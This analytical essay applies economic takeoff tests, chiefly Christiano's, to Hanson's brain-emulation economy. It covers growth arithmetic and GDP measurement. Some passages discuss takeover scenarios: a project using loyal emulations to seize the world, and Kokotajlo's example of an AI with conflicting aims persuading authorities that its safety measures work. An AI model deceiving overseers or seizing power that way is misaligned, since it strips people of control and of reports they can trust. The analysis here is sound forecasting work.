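In that exchange, Hanson started from the view that a leader couldn't get far ahead. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. There are probably only a few workable ways to emulate a brain, so rivals could copy the winner's method. He therefore doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead. He thought a leading nation might, at most, dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

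Shulman replied that the leader wouldn't sell its ems straight away. It would set them to work on better emulation software, so that a project with a few thousand human experts would suddenly have millions of copies of its best ones. He described this with a small model. Let *s* be the project's knowledge, measured in years of research, *h* its hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

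d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

and in the short run *h* is fixed. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If efficiency rises more slowly than that, growth slows down in percentage terms. If it rises faster, growth keeps accelerating with no new hardware at all. A government could also increase *h* enormously by handing the project its server farms.

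Hanson thought this was mistaken about cost. A firm that uses its own ems for research gives up the rent others would have paid for them, so they aren't really cheap. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that the leader would earn a far higher return on research than anyone else while it alone knew how to make ems worth their cost. Hanson's point about rent holds once rivals can hire the ems. Before that, rivals can fund their own attempts to make ems, but they can't hire the same researchers.

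Even Hanson's figures allow a local takeoff. If the leader has cheap ems a year before anyone else, and doubles its output every month while the rest of the world grows as usual, its output would grow 4,096-fold that year. It could start with about a four-thousandth of world output and still overtake everyone else combined. With a lead of only one month, its output would double.

But monthly doubling describes a whole economy. A single project would have to buy most of its chips, power and materials from outsiders, who would share in its gains. Hanson lists this kind of interdependence among the factors that stop a winner from pulling away. Software doesn't depend on suppliers in the same way, which is why Shulman's case relies on it so heavily.

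The leading project would also need its ems to stay loyal. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so copies of one person might not stay united for long. Shulman suggested that the project could choose loyal people to scan, test copies of them exhaustively, and keep restoring the workforce from earlier saved versions.

In a later post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman argued that the question of loyalty is also a problem for Hanson's own scenario. He described a server farm with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, offer to work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and face deletion. Shulman argued that if ems would accept this peacefully, they would be obedient enough for one project to use them to take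 over the world, and if they wouldn't, the humans who own the hardware would probably lose it.

He may have made the choice too stark, because ems could obey the law without being willing to help one project seize power. Alice might also see her deletion differently if a retired copy of her lived on. But he was right that Hanson's peaceful, competitive economy needs an explanation of why workers would go along with it.

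Yudkowsky, who defended local takeoff for self-improving AI, didn't think Hanson's ems amounted to an intelligence explosion. He called the scenario "just more of the same but faster", though he doubted it would stay that way. He argued that anyone who could make emulation software a thousand times more efficient without driving the ems insane would also know enough to make them smarter. If so, the efficiency gains that could shrink ten months to three weeks would also end the period in which every mind was human-level.

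### Newer milestones

Tom Davidson modelled AI takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy. His main measure is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. He weights each task by its economic value in 2022. He gives about even odds that this takes less than three years, and about a one in ten chance that it takes less than three months, though he calls these estimates unstable.

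Davidson allows many systems to meet the standard together, so ems copied from enough professions could do all cognitive tasks on the day they became cheap. If de novo AI could do only 15% of tasks the day before, Davidson's interval from 20% to 100% would be close to zero, about as fast as a takeoff can be. But if de novo AI had passed 20% three decades earlier, the same ems would complete a 30-year takeoff. In both cases the interval would end before monthly doubling had properly begun.

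He treats the next stage separately. His best guess is that AI which far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would follow in less than a year unless people chose to go slower, because a huge amount of AI labour would then be available for research. Shulman argued much the same about ems. Hanson, by comparison, calls a ten-month wait "long".

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, divides progress in AI into smaller steps. Its superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher do the job of the best human in their field, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kilo-ems copied from the right two people would pass both milestones at once. The next two milestones are an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research, and then one much better than the best human at every cognitive task. No individual human-level em would pass either of these,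 however many were running.

The group's more recent forecasts include an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ems copied from those experts could do this as a team, but each em would know only its own field.

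## Is it slow or fast if we measure world output?

People who care most about how advanced AI affects the world often prefer to time takeoff by world output, regardless of who or what produces it. An em economy could double every month even if no individual em reached the later milestones on the AI Futures Project's list.

The best-known definition based on world output comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Takeoff is fast if output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, also quotes Christiano's companion forecast that an eight-year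 doubling would come before the first two-year doubling.

Output that grows by 19% a year doubles in four years. So in a slow takeoff, growth would be far above today's for several years before it reached anything like Hanson's figures.

The test can only tell slow takeoffs from fast ones if "before" means that the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling starts, which is how AI Impacts reads it. If the four-year doubling only had to finish by the time the one-year doubling finished, an economy whose output stayed at 100 for three years and then suddenly jumped to 200 in the fourth would count as slow, because its output doubled over the four years. So would any other economy that never shrinks, because output four years ago can't have been higher than output one year ago.

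### Either verdict can end in monthly doubling

Christiano's test measures how abruptly growth accelerates and puts no limit on how fast growth eventually becomes. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which Yudkowsky comments on *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, Christiano illustrates a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. At 3,000% a year, output doubles about every two and a half months. Output in Hanson's em economy would double much faster than that.

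Christiano's picture of a slow takeoff ends with faster growth than this. In another post, *Hyperbolic growth*, he describes a future in which world output doubles in 20 years, then in 10, 5, 2 and 1, and then in six months. This path counts as slow because output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling starts. But if each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, then within a year of the end of the one-year doubling, output will be doubling in less than a month.

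We therefore can't tell from Hanson's figure of one month alone whether his scenario is slow or fast. We also need to know how long the economy takes to reach that growth rate from today's.

### Hanson's three eras

Hanson estimates the length of the transition from the same trend in past growth he uses to support monthly doubling. The trend covers the foraging, farming and industrial eras, which had doubling times of about 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years. Each era has seen between seven and ten doublings so far, and each transition took much less time than a single doubling in the previous era.

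If the pattern continues, Hanson expects another era to begin within a century or so. The book says the economy might then take roughly five years to go from today's growth rate to doubling every few weeks or months. In a later blog post, *ai risk again*, he says the transition would last roughly a decade and end with output doubling every few months or faster. He presents both estimates as extrapolations from past trends.

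The statistical work behind these eras comes from an older paper, Hanson's (1998) *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Hanson took estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long and replaced the oldest ones with newer population figures, which gave him 54 data points going back to two million BC. A single curve that accelerates continuously missed the data by 10% on average and predicted infinite output in 2004. A sum of four terms, each growing at a steady rate, missed by only 1.8%, though it had more numbers to adjust.

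He preferred a third version, with three growth rates and adjustable transitions between them. It gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next speed-up resembles one of the earlier ones. The simple sum gives a much wider range, from under three weeks to four years. A month falls inside that range, but if growth settled at a doubling every four years, output would never double in one year.

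World growth also hasn't moved in the direction his preferred version implied, which is a reason to distrust it. That version treated the industrial era as still speeding up, towards a doubling of output every 6.3 years, and had the new pace overtaking the old one around 2020.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects more broadly that nobody has given a rule for when such trends apply. A huge nuclear bomb could wreck an economy in minutes, much faster than any transition in Hanson's data. We would work out what the bomb does rather than treat the data as evidence that it was harmless. In the comments, Hanson replies that his critic calls the estimates arbitrary but offers no other basis for estimating the rates.

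Hanson has a point, since a weak basis may still be the best one available. But we can't tell from two earlier transitions whether the next will take five years or ten, and Christiano's test depends on that difference.

### Will growth accelerate at all?

The industrial economy has also been slowing down. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s but by only about 3.5% a year roughly three doublings later. Earlier in history, three doublings had almost always brought faster growth. The commenter suggests that the world economy may never again grow as fast as it already has, and cites long-range projections in which growth keeps falling until 2050.

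In the post, Christiano acknowledges the slowdown, but he thinks projecting forty years of slowing growth indefinitely into the future is more speculative than expecting the much longer acceleration to resume.

Even people who expect AI to automate most work disagree about whether explosive growth would follow. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, one side gives explosive growth a 65% chance once AI does the vast majority of today's tasks. The other side expects growth to pick up but gives explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance, mostly at the low end of what would count as explosive.

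Christiano's test doesn't apply if world output never doubles within a single year. Output that grew by 20% a year forever would double every 3.8 years, but no one-year doubling would ever follow, so there would be no takeoff in his sense, slow or fast.

### Five years or ten?

Neither Hanson nor Christiano has applied the test to Hanson's transition, so the arithmetic below is not theirs. It depends on how growth rises from its old pace to its new one. The simplest assumption is that the growth rate itself increases exponentially, at a rate *k* per year.

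Output doubles once during the first one-year doubling. In the year before that, growth was lower by a factor of e^−*k*, so output went through only e^−*k* of a doubling. (Two half-doublings, of about 41% each, make a whole one.) In the year before that it went through e^−2*k* of a doubling, and so on. The four years before the one-year doubling contain at least one complete doubling if

e^−*k* + e^−2*k* + e^−3*k* + e^−4*k* ≥ 1

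The takeoff is slow if *k* is at most 0.656, which means that the growth rate takes at least 1.06 years to double. Otherwise, it is fast.

An economy that goes from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month multiplies its growth rate by 180, because there are 180 months in 15 years. If the transition takes *L* years, *k* is ln 180 ÷ *L*, or about 5.19 ÷ *L*. If *k* is 0.656, the transition takes 7.9 years.

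The table shows cases on either side of that line, assuming that output doubles steadily every 15 years until the transition begins. It also includes Christiano's companion forecast about eight-year and two-year doublings. Growth of 100% or more in the last two columns means output doubled in time for the takeoff to count as slow.

| Length of transition | Growth rate doubles every | Output growth in the 4 years before the first 1-year doubling | Output growth in the 8 years before the first 2-year doubling |
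|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 53% (fast) | 48% (fast) |
| 8 years | 13 months | 102% (slow) | 59% (fast) |
| 10 years | 16 months | 144% (slow) | 70% (fast) |
| 15 years | 24 months | 251% (slow) | 103% (slow) |

By Christiano's main test, the five-year transition in Hanson's book is a fast takeoff, and the decade-long transition in Hanson's later post is a slow one. In both cases, the economy ends up doubling every month.

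Christiano predicted that world output would double over eight years before it first doubled in two, and that it would double over four years before it first doubled in one. A ten-year transition would fulfill only the second prediction. To fulfill both, the transition would have to last about fourteen and a half years, because today's growth is so slow that eight years of it contribute only about half a doubling.

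World output also includes output from sources other than ems. Suppose that AI built without copying a brain raises world growth to 20% a year for four years before the first cheap em. Output will have doubled in those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow even if ems make the economy double every month starting the following week.

### Has it happened before?

AI Impacts searched economic history for growth that counts as fast under Christiano's test. It took estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, mostly De Long's, and calculated for each date how long output had taken to double. It then checked whether an earlier doubling, taking at most four times as long, had finished before that one started.

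Two periods seem to fail this check. World output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The evidence for the earlier case is thin. At the last growth rate recorded before 10,000 BC, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, but very few data points support that figure.

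The 300 years after 1300 nearly count as a fast takeoff. World output doubled in that time and hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before it. However, output had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, so the period doesn't technically count. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and some of the later growth was presumably recovery.

Both apparent cases come from around the beginning of farming, not the industrial revolution. On Christiano's own list, also drawn from De Long's figures, the first eight doublings after the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. No doubling on that list took less than a third as long as the one before it.

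The start of farming can be called a fast takeoff because the change was abrupt compared with the much slower growth before it. Nobody alive at the time could have noticed, since output that doubles in a thousand years grows by only 0.07% a year.

These precedents are weak evidence. AI Impacts' page has carried a warning since May 2020 that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong". Estimates of world output six thousand years ago are also largely estimates of population. Hanson, too, found a sharp transition to farming and a gradual one to industry, but he relied on much of the same data, so his result doesn't independently confirm AI Impacts' result.

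His model does help to show what could make an em takeoff sharp or gradual. Let *x* be the output that the old way of life would produce and *y* the output of the new one. Hanson combines them as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where *a* measures how far the new economy replaces the old. If *a* is 1, the two simply add up. A higher value makes the transition sharper, and a lower one makes it more gradual, because each economy then raises the value of the other. He estimated 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, he suggests, while better farms freed workers for industry and industry improved the farms.

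We can apply the same formula to an em economy that doubles every month alongside an ordinary economy that doubles every 15 years (again, this is not Hanson's calculation). If their outputs add up, world output grows by only 20% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast by a wide margin. That 20% is just ordinary growth, because the ems still produce too little to raise the total noticeably. If ems instead fit in as gradually as industry did, output grows by 110% in those four years, and the takeoff is narrowly slow.

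An em can do almost any office job that a human can, so the two compete as workers, much as hunters and farmers did, which suggests a sharp transition. But the first ems would need chips, electricity and buildings from the existing economy, and would make these more valuable. The formula also has ems growing at their full monthly rate from the first day, but if early ems were very expensive, their numbers would grow only as quickly as their costs fell, which could take years.

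### A gradual rise that arrives suddenly

The same arithmetic applies to AI in general. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part can grow steadily for many years while it is still too small to affect the total. By the time it is large enough to show up in world output, AI may be about to transform the economy. A takeoff could therefore fail Christiano's test even if the technology improved gradually.

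A long reply below the post, apparently by Christiano since its writer claims the original forecast as his own, gives a numerical example. Suppose total output is the sum of AI and human output, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year, from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output first doubles within a year on the last step, from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years it rose from 101 to 200, and a little growth in human output would make that a full doubling. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff.

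If AI output instead quadruples every year, total output grows by only about 50%, plus whatever human output adds, in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast. Ems that doubled every month would be far past the line between slow and fast.

The reply's writer thinks that AI output was already more than tripling each year, but expects several things to slow the takeoff down:

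- People and AI systems can produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. The writer thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that one form of this, in which AI can do short tasks but not yet long ones, would be enough to guarantee a slow takeoff.
- Research needs computers and experiments as well as labour, so twice as many researchers don't produce twice as much progress.
- Part of AI's growth came from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to keep up as the sums get larger.

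Progress could also accelerate sooner because almost all AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. It could then speed up when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions.

The writer once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% and now puts it at 40% to 50%. Almost all of that is for worlds close to the line between slow and fast, with less than 10% for a very abrupt leap. Another commenter thinks people and AI would add so little to each other's work that we can ignore the effect, which would make a fast takeoff more likely.

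Whether people and machines are worth more together matters less for ems than for early AI systems. A chatbot that can write a report but can't run a project still needs a project manager, and the pair may be worth more than either alone. An em copied from a project manager can run the project. Simply adding human and machine output is therefore closer to correct for ems than for early AI systems, and that simple sum gives a fast takeoff.

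The reply suggests that the most important question may be how much revenue AI earns before it transforms the economy. If that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff is slow depends heavily on how investors value AI's future. Emulation has no comparable record of growing revenue, because there is no market for a partly emulated person.

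### Would a slightly worse em be nearly as useful?

Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff is that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the best one. He expects AI that can double output in a year to come after AI that can raise growth to a lesser but still remarkable level.

In the transcript, Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier versions but doubts that they will have much effect. He points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. He also asks which cryptocurrency had nearly all the ideas behind Bitcoin a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Even useful AI would have to get past regulators and reluctant customers before it could double world output in four years. As of 2021, he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligent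 AI suddenly killed everyone. On that view, there would be neither a four-year doubling first nor any years of 3,000% growth.

Brain emulation seems at first to fit Yudkowsky's argument unusually well. An emulation with small errors throughout might be unable to speak, rather than just slightly worse at accounting. Scanning could therefore improve for years without adding anything to world output, until an emulation worked well enough to do a job.

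The price of ems could fall gradually, even if their abilities had appeared suddenly. An em that cost a million dollars a year to run would be worth running only for a few of the best-paid jobs. At a hundred thousand dollars a year, it would be worth running for many more. If costs took a decade to fall that far, output might rise gradually enough for a slow takeoff. But if the efficiency gains that Hanson expects came within weeks, there would be no time for a four-year doubling.

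The transition in Hanson's book is fast by Christiano's test, even though Hanson defended a gradual takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as having taken over from him as the leading defender of that view, although Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### What "slow" means here

Christiano's choice of the word "slow" has annoyed people on both sides of the debate. One section of *Takeoff Speeds* is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He meant that in a slow takeoff, AI begins to transform the world sooner, well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He wrote that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today rather than from when superintelligence comes within reach.

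A more common complaint is that people take "slow" to mean a long time by the calendar. Some would prefer to call such a takeoff *smooth* and its opposite *sharp*, or to return to the older terms *soft* and *hard*. A smooth takeoff could even finish sooner than a sharp one. If people put early AI systems or early ems to work as soon as they are useful, those workers help develop the next ones, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody gets much help until near the end.

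"Smooth" would be less misleading than "slow", but it doesn't quite describe the test either, because the test depends on how steeply the growth curve climbs. In the worked example, the curve is smooth whether the transition takes five years or ten, but only the ten-year version passes.

A takeoff that counts as slow doesn't leave much time either. In the five-year transition, the economy starts doubling every month a little under two years after it completes its first one-year doubling. In the ten-year transition, which counts as slow, this takes a little over four years. Output grows about 660-fold in the last year of that period.

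## Does doubling output mean that the world has changed twice as much?

An economy that grows 660-fold in a year may have developed radically new technologies, or it may just be producing 660 times as much of the same goods. The growth figure is the same in both cases, but the world would be much stranger in the first.

### Copies and ideas

An em economy could grow without waiting for better ideas, because factories could make more ems. In Angle Journal, Hanson expects an early em era in which most growth comes from adding labour and capital. Land and raw materials would run out eventually, but he thinks the em economy could become enormous before that mattered much.

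We can measure the difference with an example from Robin Hanson's argument for a long age of em. He thinks today's economy doubles only when people have, on average, doubled their abilities across all industries. We can call that one step of innovation. If half of the em economy's growth comes from making more ems, each step takes two doublings of output, so twelve monthly doublings contain six steps.

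Our output takes 15 years to double, so we complete one step of innovation every 15 years. The six steps in an em year therefore equal 90 years of innovation at our pace. That is a lot, but it is half of the 180 years' worth we would expect from output alone.

| Share of em growth that comes from innovation | Steps of innovation in a year | Years of innovation at today's pace | Growth in output per em |
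|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 180 | 4,096-fold |
| Half (Hanson's example) | 6 | 90 | 64-fold |
| One tenth | 1.2 | 18 | 2.3-fold |
| None | 0 | 0 | none |

The last column assumes that output is the number of ems multiplied by what each one makes, and that ems don't change speed. In Hanson's example, there are 64 times as many ems at the end of the year and each makes 64 times as much, so output is 64 × 64, or 4,096, times as large.

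The one-half share for technology is only an illustration. If most early growth comes from added labour and capital, as Hanson expects, an em year contains fewer than six steps. Even if technology accounted for only one tenth of growth, 18 years' worth of new technology would arrive in twelve months.

The figure for today is also rough, because some of today's growth comes from adding people and machines. The more sceptical side in Asterisk's debate looks at output per person, which grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century, doubling every 35 years. At that pace, six doublings would equal 210 years of growth.

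The same speaker calculates that 20% growth for ten years would fit about 90 years of technological progress into a decade, as much time as it took to go from covered wagons to rocket ships. This holds if output *per person* grows by 20% a year. If all the extra output came from extra people, the decade would end with six times as many people using the same technology.

Six times as many wagons can still matter a great deal, because they need more land, wood and roads. A country with six times as many soldiers will probably win its wars even if nobody has improved the rifle. Growth by copying can therefore change who holds power as much as the output figures suggest, even though it changes daily life less.

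### Less from each mind

Output per em stays level in the last row of the table, but it could also fall while total output explodes.

Suppose a firm employs ten human engineers, who each produce $100 worth of work an hour. It also has plenty of work that it would never pay a person to do, such as checking every drawing a third time, because that work is worth only $5 an hour. When ems become available that cost $1 an hour to run, the firm puts 990 of them on the checking. Its output rises from $1,000 to $5,950 an hour, almost sixfold. Output per mind falls from $100 to just under $6 an hour, although each engineer still produces $100.

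An em's owner will make another copy whenever the copy earns more than its hardware costs, even if it produces far less than the average worker. Shortages could also lower average output per em. If the number of ems doubled 13 times in a year, but a shortage of copper or building land held output to 12 doublings, the average em would produce half as much as before.

Output per mind is a poor measure of innovation in an em economy because new ideas raise it, while cheap labour lowers it by making trivial work worth doing. A kilo-em also has to be counted as a thousand minds. Otherwise, output per mind would seem to jump whenever a firm replaced many slow ems with one fast one.

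### Two goods and three answers

A figure like 4,096 makes total output look more definite than it is. To add up office work and land, statisticians have to put a price on each, and the result depends heavily on which year's prices they use.

Imagine an economy that produces only two things, thinking (designs, accounts, legal advice) and the use of land. People buy 50 units of each at $1 a unit. Thinking then becomes much cheaper, while land doesn't. If people go on spending $50 on each, they get the same amount of land and far more thinking. Here is how much total output has grown:

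| Method | Thinking becomes 10 times cheaper | Thinking becomes 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Value everything at the old prices | 5.5-fold | about 5,000-fold |
| Value everything at the new prices | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| Update the prices continuously | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |

At the new prices, the original 50 units of thinking and 50 of land would cost $55 in the first case and almost exactly $50 in the second. People now spend $100, so output has grown 1.8-fold in the first case and twofold in the second. A thousand times more progress in one half of the economy raises measured output by only a tenth, because land now makes up nearly all of the original goods' cost.

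Updating the prices continuously, or *chaining*, is the usual way to measure growth over long periods. Statisticians calculate growth for each short period, weighting each good by its share of spending, and multiply the results together. This avoids both extremes, but measured growth then depends on what people choose to buy. If they had all the thinking they wanted and spent 1% of their money on it, doubling the amount of thinking every year would add only about one percentage point to annual growth.

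New goods make the problem worse. If people start spending most of their money on something that nobody sold before, and its production grows slowly, overall growth can fall while factories turn out all the older goods faster than ever. Trammell and Ho, in *Economics of AI*, discuss what growth figures measure, and the economist Phil Trammell remarks there that real GDP "is not a quantity". (Real GDP is a country's output after adjusting for changes in prices.)

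Growth by pure copying avoids this difficulty. If an economy makes 4,096 times as much of every good and relative prices stay the same, all three methods give 4,096. The figure is therefore most reliable when the economy only makes more of what it already made. The more an em economy innovates, the more its measured growth depends on the statisticians' method.

### Output for whom?

Most of what an em economy produces would be for ems, partly because output can't double every month unless people reinvest most of it. In the AK model, if capital produced ten times its own value every year, monthly doubling would require putting 83% of output into new capital, including the computers for next month's workers. Ems would also need electricity, cooling and somewhere to put the hardware.

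In a reply that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says he wrote little about humans in his book because "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". Caplan objects that the lives of biological humans are, by normal standards, the most important part of the story. We can't tell from world output whether they would grow rich from the em economy, since a thousandfold rise in output might consist almost entirely of things that no human ever uses.

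### Too late before growth, or after it

People who worry about AI often watch economic growth to estimate how long they have to prevent a disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth is a poor guide to this. He proposes watching instead for the *point of no return*, when we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI.

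His main argument is that the AI abilities that would speed up the economy may differ from those that would cause a point of no return, and that each would take effect after a delay. Unless the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar, either event could come years before the other. He thinks anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why.

Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return would probably come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people whose work it does, and companies have to design products and build factories. But a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could still guide a political faction to power. Several of his other examples also leave growth unchanged for a while:

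- Rival powers could keep their best AI research secret instead of selling it.
- Persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do about the risks.
- An AI whose aims conflicted with ours could simply persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked, which might be much easier than transforming an economy.

This mismatch between output and change can reverse the result of Christiano's test, which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its own thinking. The AI is too expensive to do most jobs, so growth rises gradually and the test counts the takeoff as slow, even though the AI is clever enough to overcome its opponents soon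 after it starts running.

He suggests judging a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, including whether small failures give us warning, many people take the risk seriously, and several projects share the lead.

His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader replies that growth had already accelerated by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. World population growth doubled between the same periods, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year.

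Kokotajlo answered with figures for world output. He thought an observer following them would not have suspected a new era until about 1700, and he argued that by then the conquests could no longer be undone. But he accepted that output in the most advanced countries was a better guide than world output, and that the example supported his view less than he had thought.

Without the example, he still has a good argument that the delays could differ. With ems, either order is easy to imagine. A government could use a few thousand very expensive copies of its best strategist to seize power before ems had any visible effect on world output. Or the em economy could grow a thousandfold while humans still owned the computers and could switch them off.

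### Growth figures that never move

Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until AI suddenly ends the world, mainly because he thinks regulation now holds back growth more than a lack of clever ideas does. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. Many governments restrict housebuilding, and he expects them to restrict AI that builds houses too. He imagines that the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it.

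In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano replies that AI could help people build things such as factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thinks it unlikely that the whole world would. He therefore thinks world output will very likely grow by 10% in some year before any such disaster, though he admits that this might come too late to be a useful warning.

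Yudkowsky didn't rule out 10% growth. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and said that if AI clearly caused the growth, events would be closer to what Christiano expected. The two had trouble finding a fair bet, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings if the world ended first.

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano treats growth as an indicator rather than as what ultimately matters, calling it "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages". He reasons that AI powerful enough to transform one part of life will usually be useful in many others. He thinks AI that can raise growth to 100% a year will probably arrive years, rather than months or decades, after AI that can raise it to 50%.

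Christiano (2018) explains in *Arguments about fast takeoff* why this matters for planning. He expects people to make their most important decisions about AI in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. His opponents picture a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

In the same post he calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first and has almost as much impact. This exception is a problem for using economic growth to judge military advantage, because nobody could have learned from growth figures in 1944 that one country was about to have a bomb that could destroy a city.

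Economic growth should be a better measure of change for ems than it would have been for the atomic bomb. Growth figures would show if an em country became strong by making more soldiers and weapons factories, but not whether a small group of ems had learned to break into every other country's computers.

### Better AI and ordinary growth

Between 2020 and 2026, AI's abilities improved much faster than world output grew. In 2020, the best chatbots struggled to hold a sensible conversation, but six years later AI systems were writing working software and solving difficult mathematics problems.

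A firm could use AI without changing much, since its staff could draft emails with a chatbot every day without reorganising their work. World output kept growing at an ordinary pace, far below the 10% a year that Christiano had proposed as a sign of what was coming, so anyone who watched only world output would have missed most of what happened to AI in those years.

The gap fits Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation and reluctant customers would keep AI out of the growth figures. It also fits Christiano's view, because AI could be growing quickly but still be too small a part of the economy to affect the total. New technologies have also often taken time to raise output. Factory owners, for example, had to rearrange their buildings around electric motors before they got the full benefit.

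*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests we may need another term for a world where very strong AI tools aren't making everybody rich. The post considers the possibility that governments will keep AI from transforming housing or medicine unless AI is powerful enough to transform politics first.

With ems, output would grow faster than the minds' abilities. An office could give an em the job it now gives a person, without first working out how to use a new kind of tool, so output could rise as quickly as factories made hardware. But no new mind would be more capable than the person it came from. The best em's score on a fixed set of difficult tests might barely change in a year while the economy grew 4,096-fold.

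## Would it feel gentle to biological humans?

A biological human who owned some shares could spend the year in which output grows 4,096-fold relaxing. She might end it extremely rich, with no idea of what had happened. Whether the change felt gentle to her depends on whether "gentle" means that people live well while it happens or that they can follow events closely enough to understand their own situation.

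### Rich without wages

In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT IDE, a digital-economy institute, Hanson says all humans would quickly have to retire. People and ordinary machines are so different that each does some jobs better, but ems are so much like people that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at nearly all of them. He expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

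People would live on their investments. Humans own everything the em economy would grow out of, including land, shares and patents. Hanson expects total human wealth to rise fast while the human share of all wealth falls.

Suppose the economy doubles every month but human assets take 1.1 months to double, for example because people earn the economy's growth rate on what they own and spend about an eleventh of the return. In a year, their assets would double 10.9 times, making people about 1,900 times richer. The economy would have grown 4,096-fold, so the human share would have fallen to 47% of its starting level. The table shows how much this result depends on the gap between the two doubling times.

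| Human assets double every | Human wealth after one year (start = 1) | Share after one year (start = 100%) | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 months | 1,900 | 47% | 22% |
| 1.5 months | 256 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 months | 64 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Even in the last row, people are 64 times richer after a year, although their share of the world's wealth has almost vanished.

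In the 1.1-month case, someone who started with $100,000 could spend about $6,300 a month at first, increase that every week, and still have $190 million at the end of the year. In *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander pictures humans as "a sort of doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who would spend more on a cheeseburger than thousands of ems would need to live in luxury for life.

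These calculations assume that prices stay constant. If the price of land, which factories can't make, doubled every month along with output, people in the 1.1-month case could afford 1,900 times as many manufactured goods after a year, but less than half as much land.

Property rights also protect only what somebody owns, and nobody owns sunlight or the air that em cities would heat. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* estimated that an industry that started at today's cement output and doubled every month could surround the sun with solar collectors in about two years.

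Hanson describes humans in this world as marginal. In his main Econlib review, Bryan Caplan finds that a bizarre word for people who would be fabulously wealthy. In a 2016 Econlib follow-up, he asks whether anyone should pity General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars themselves. Hanson replies that he chose the word because his audiences complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while.

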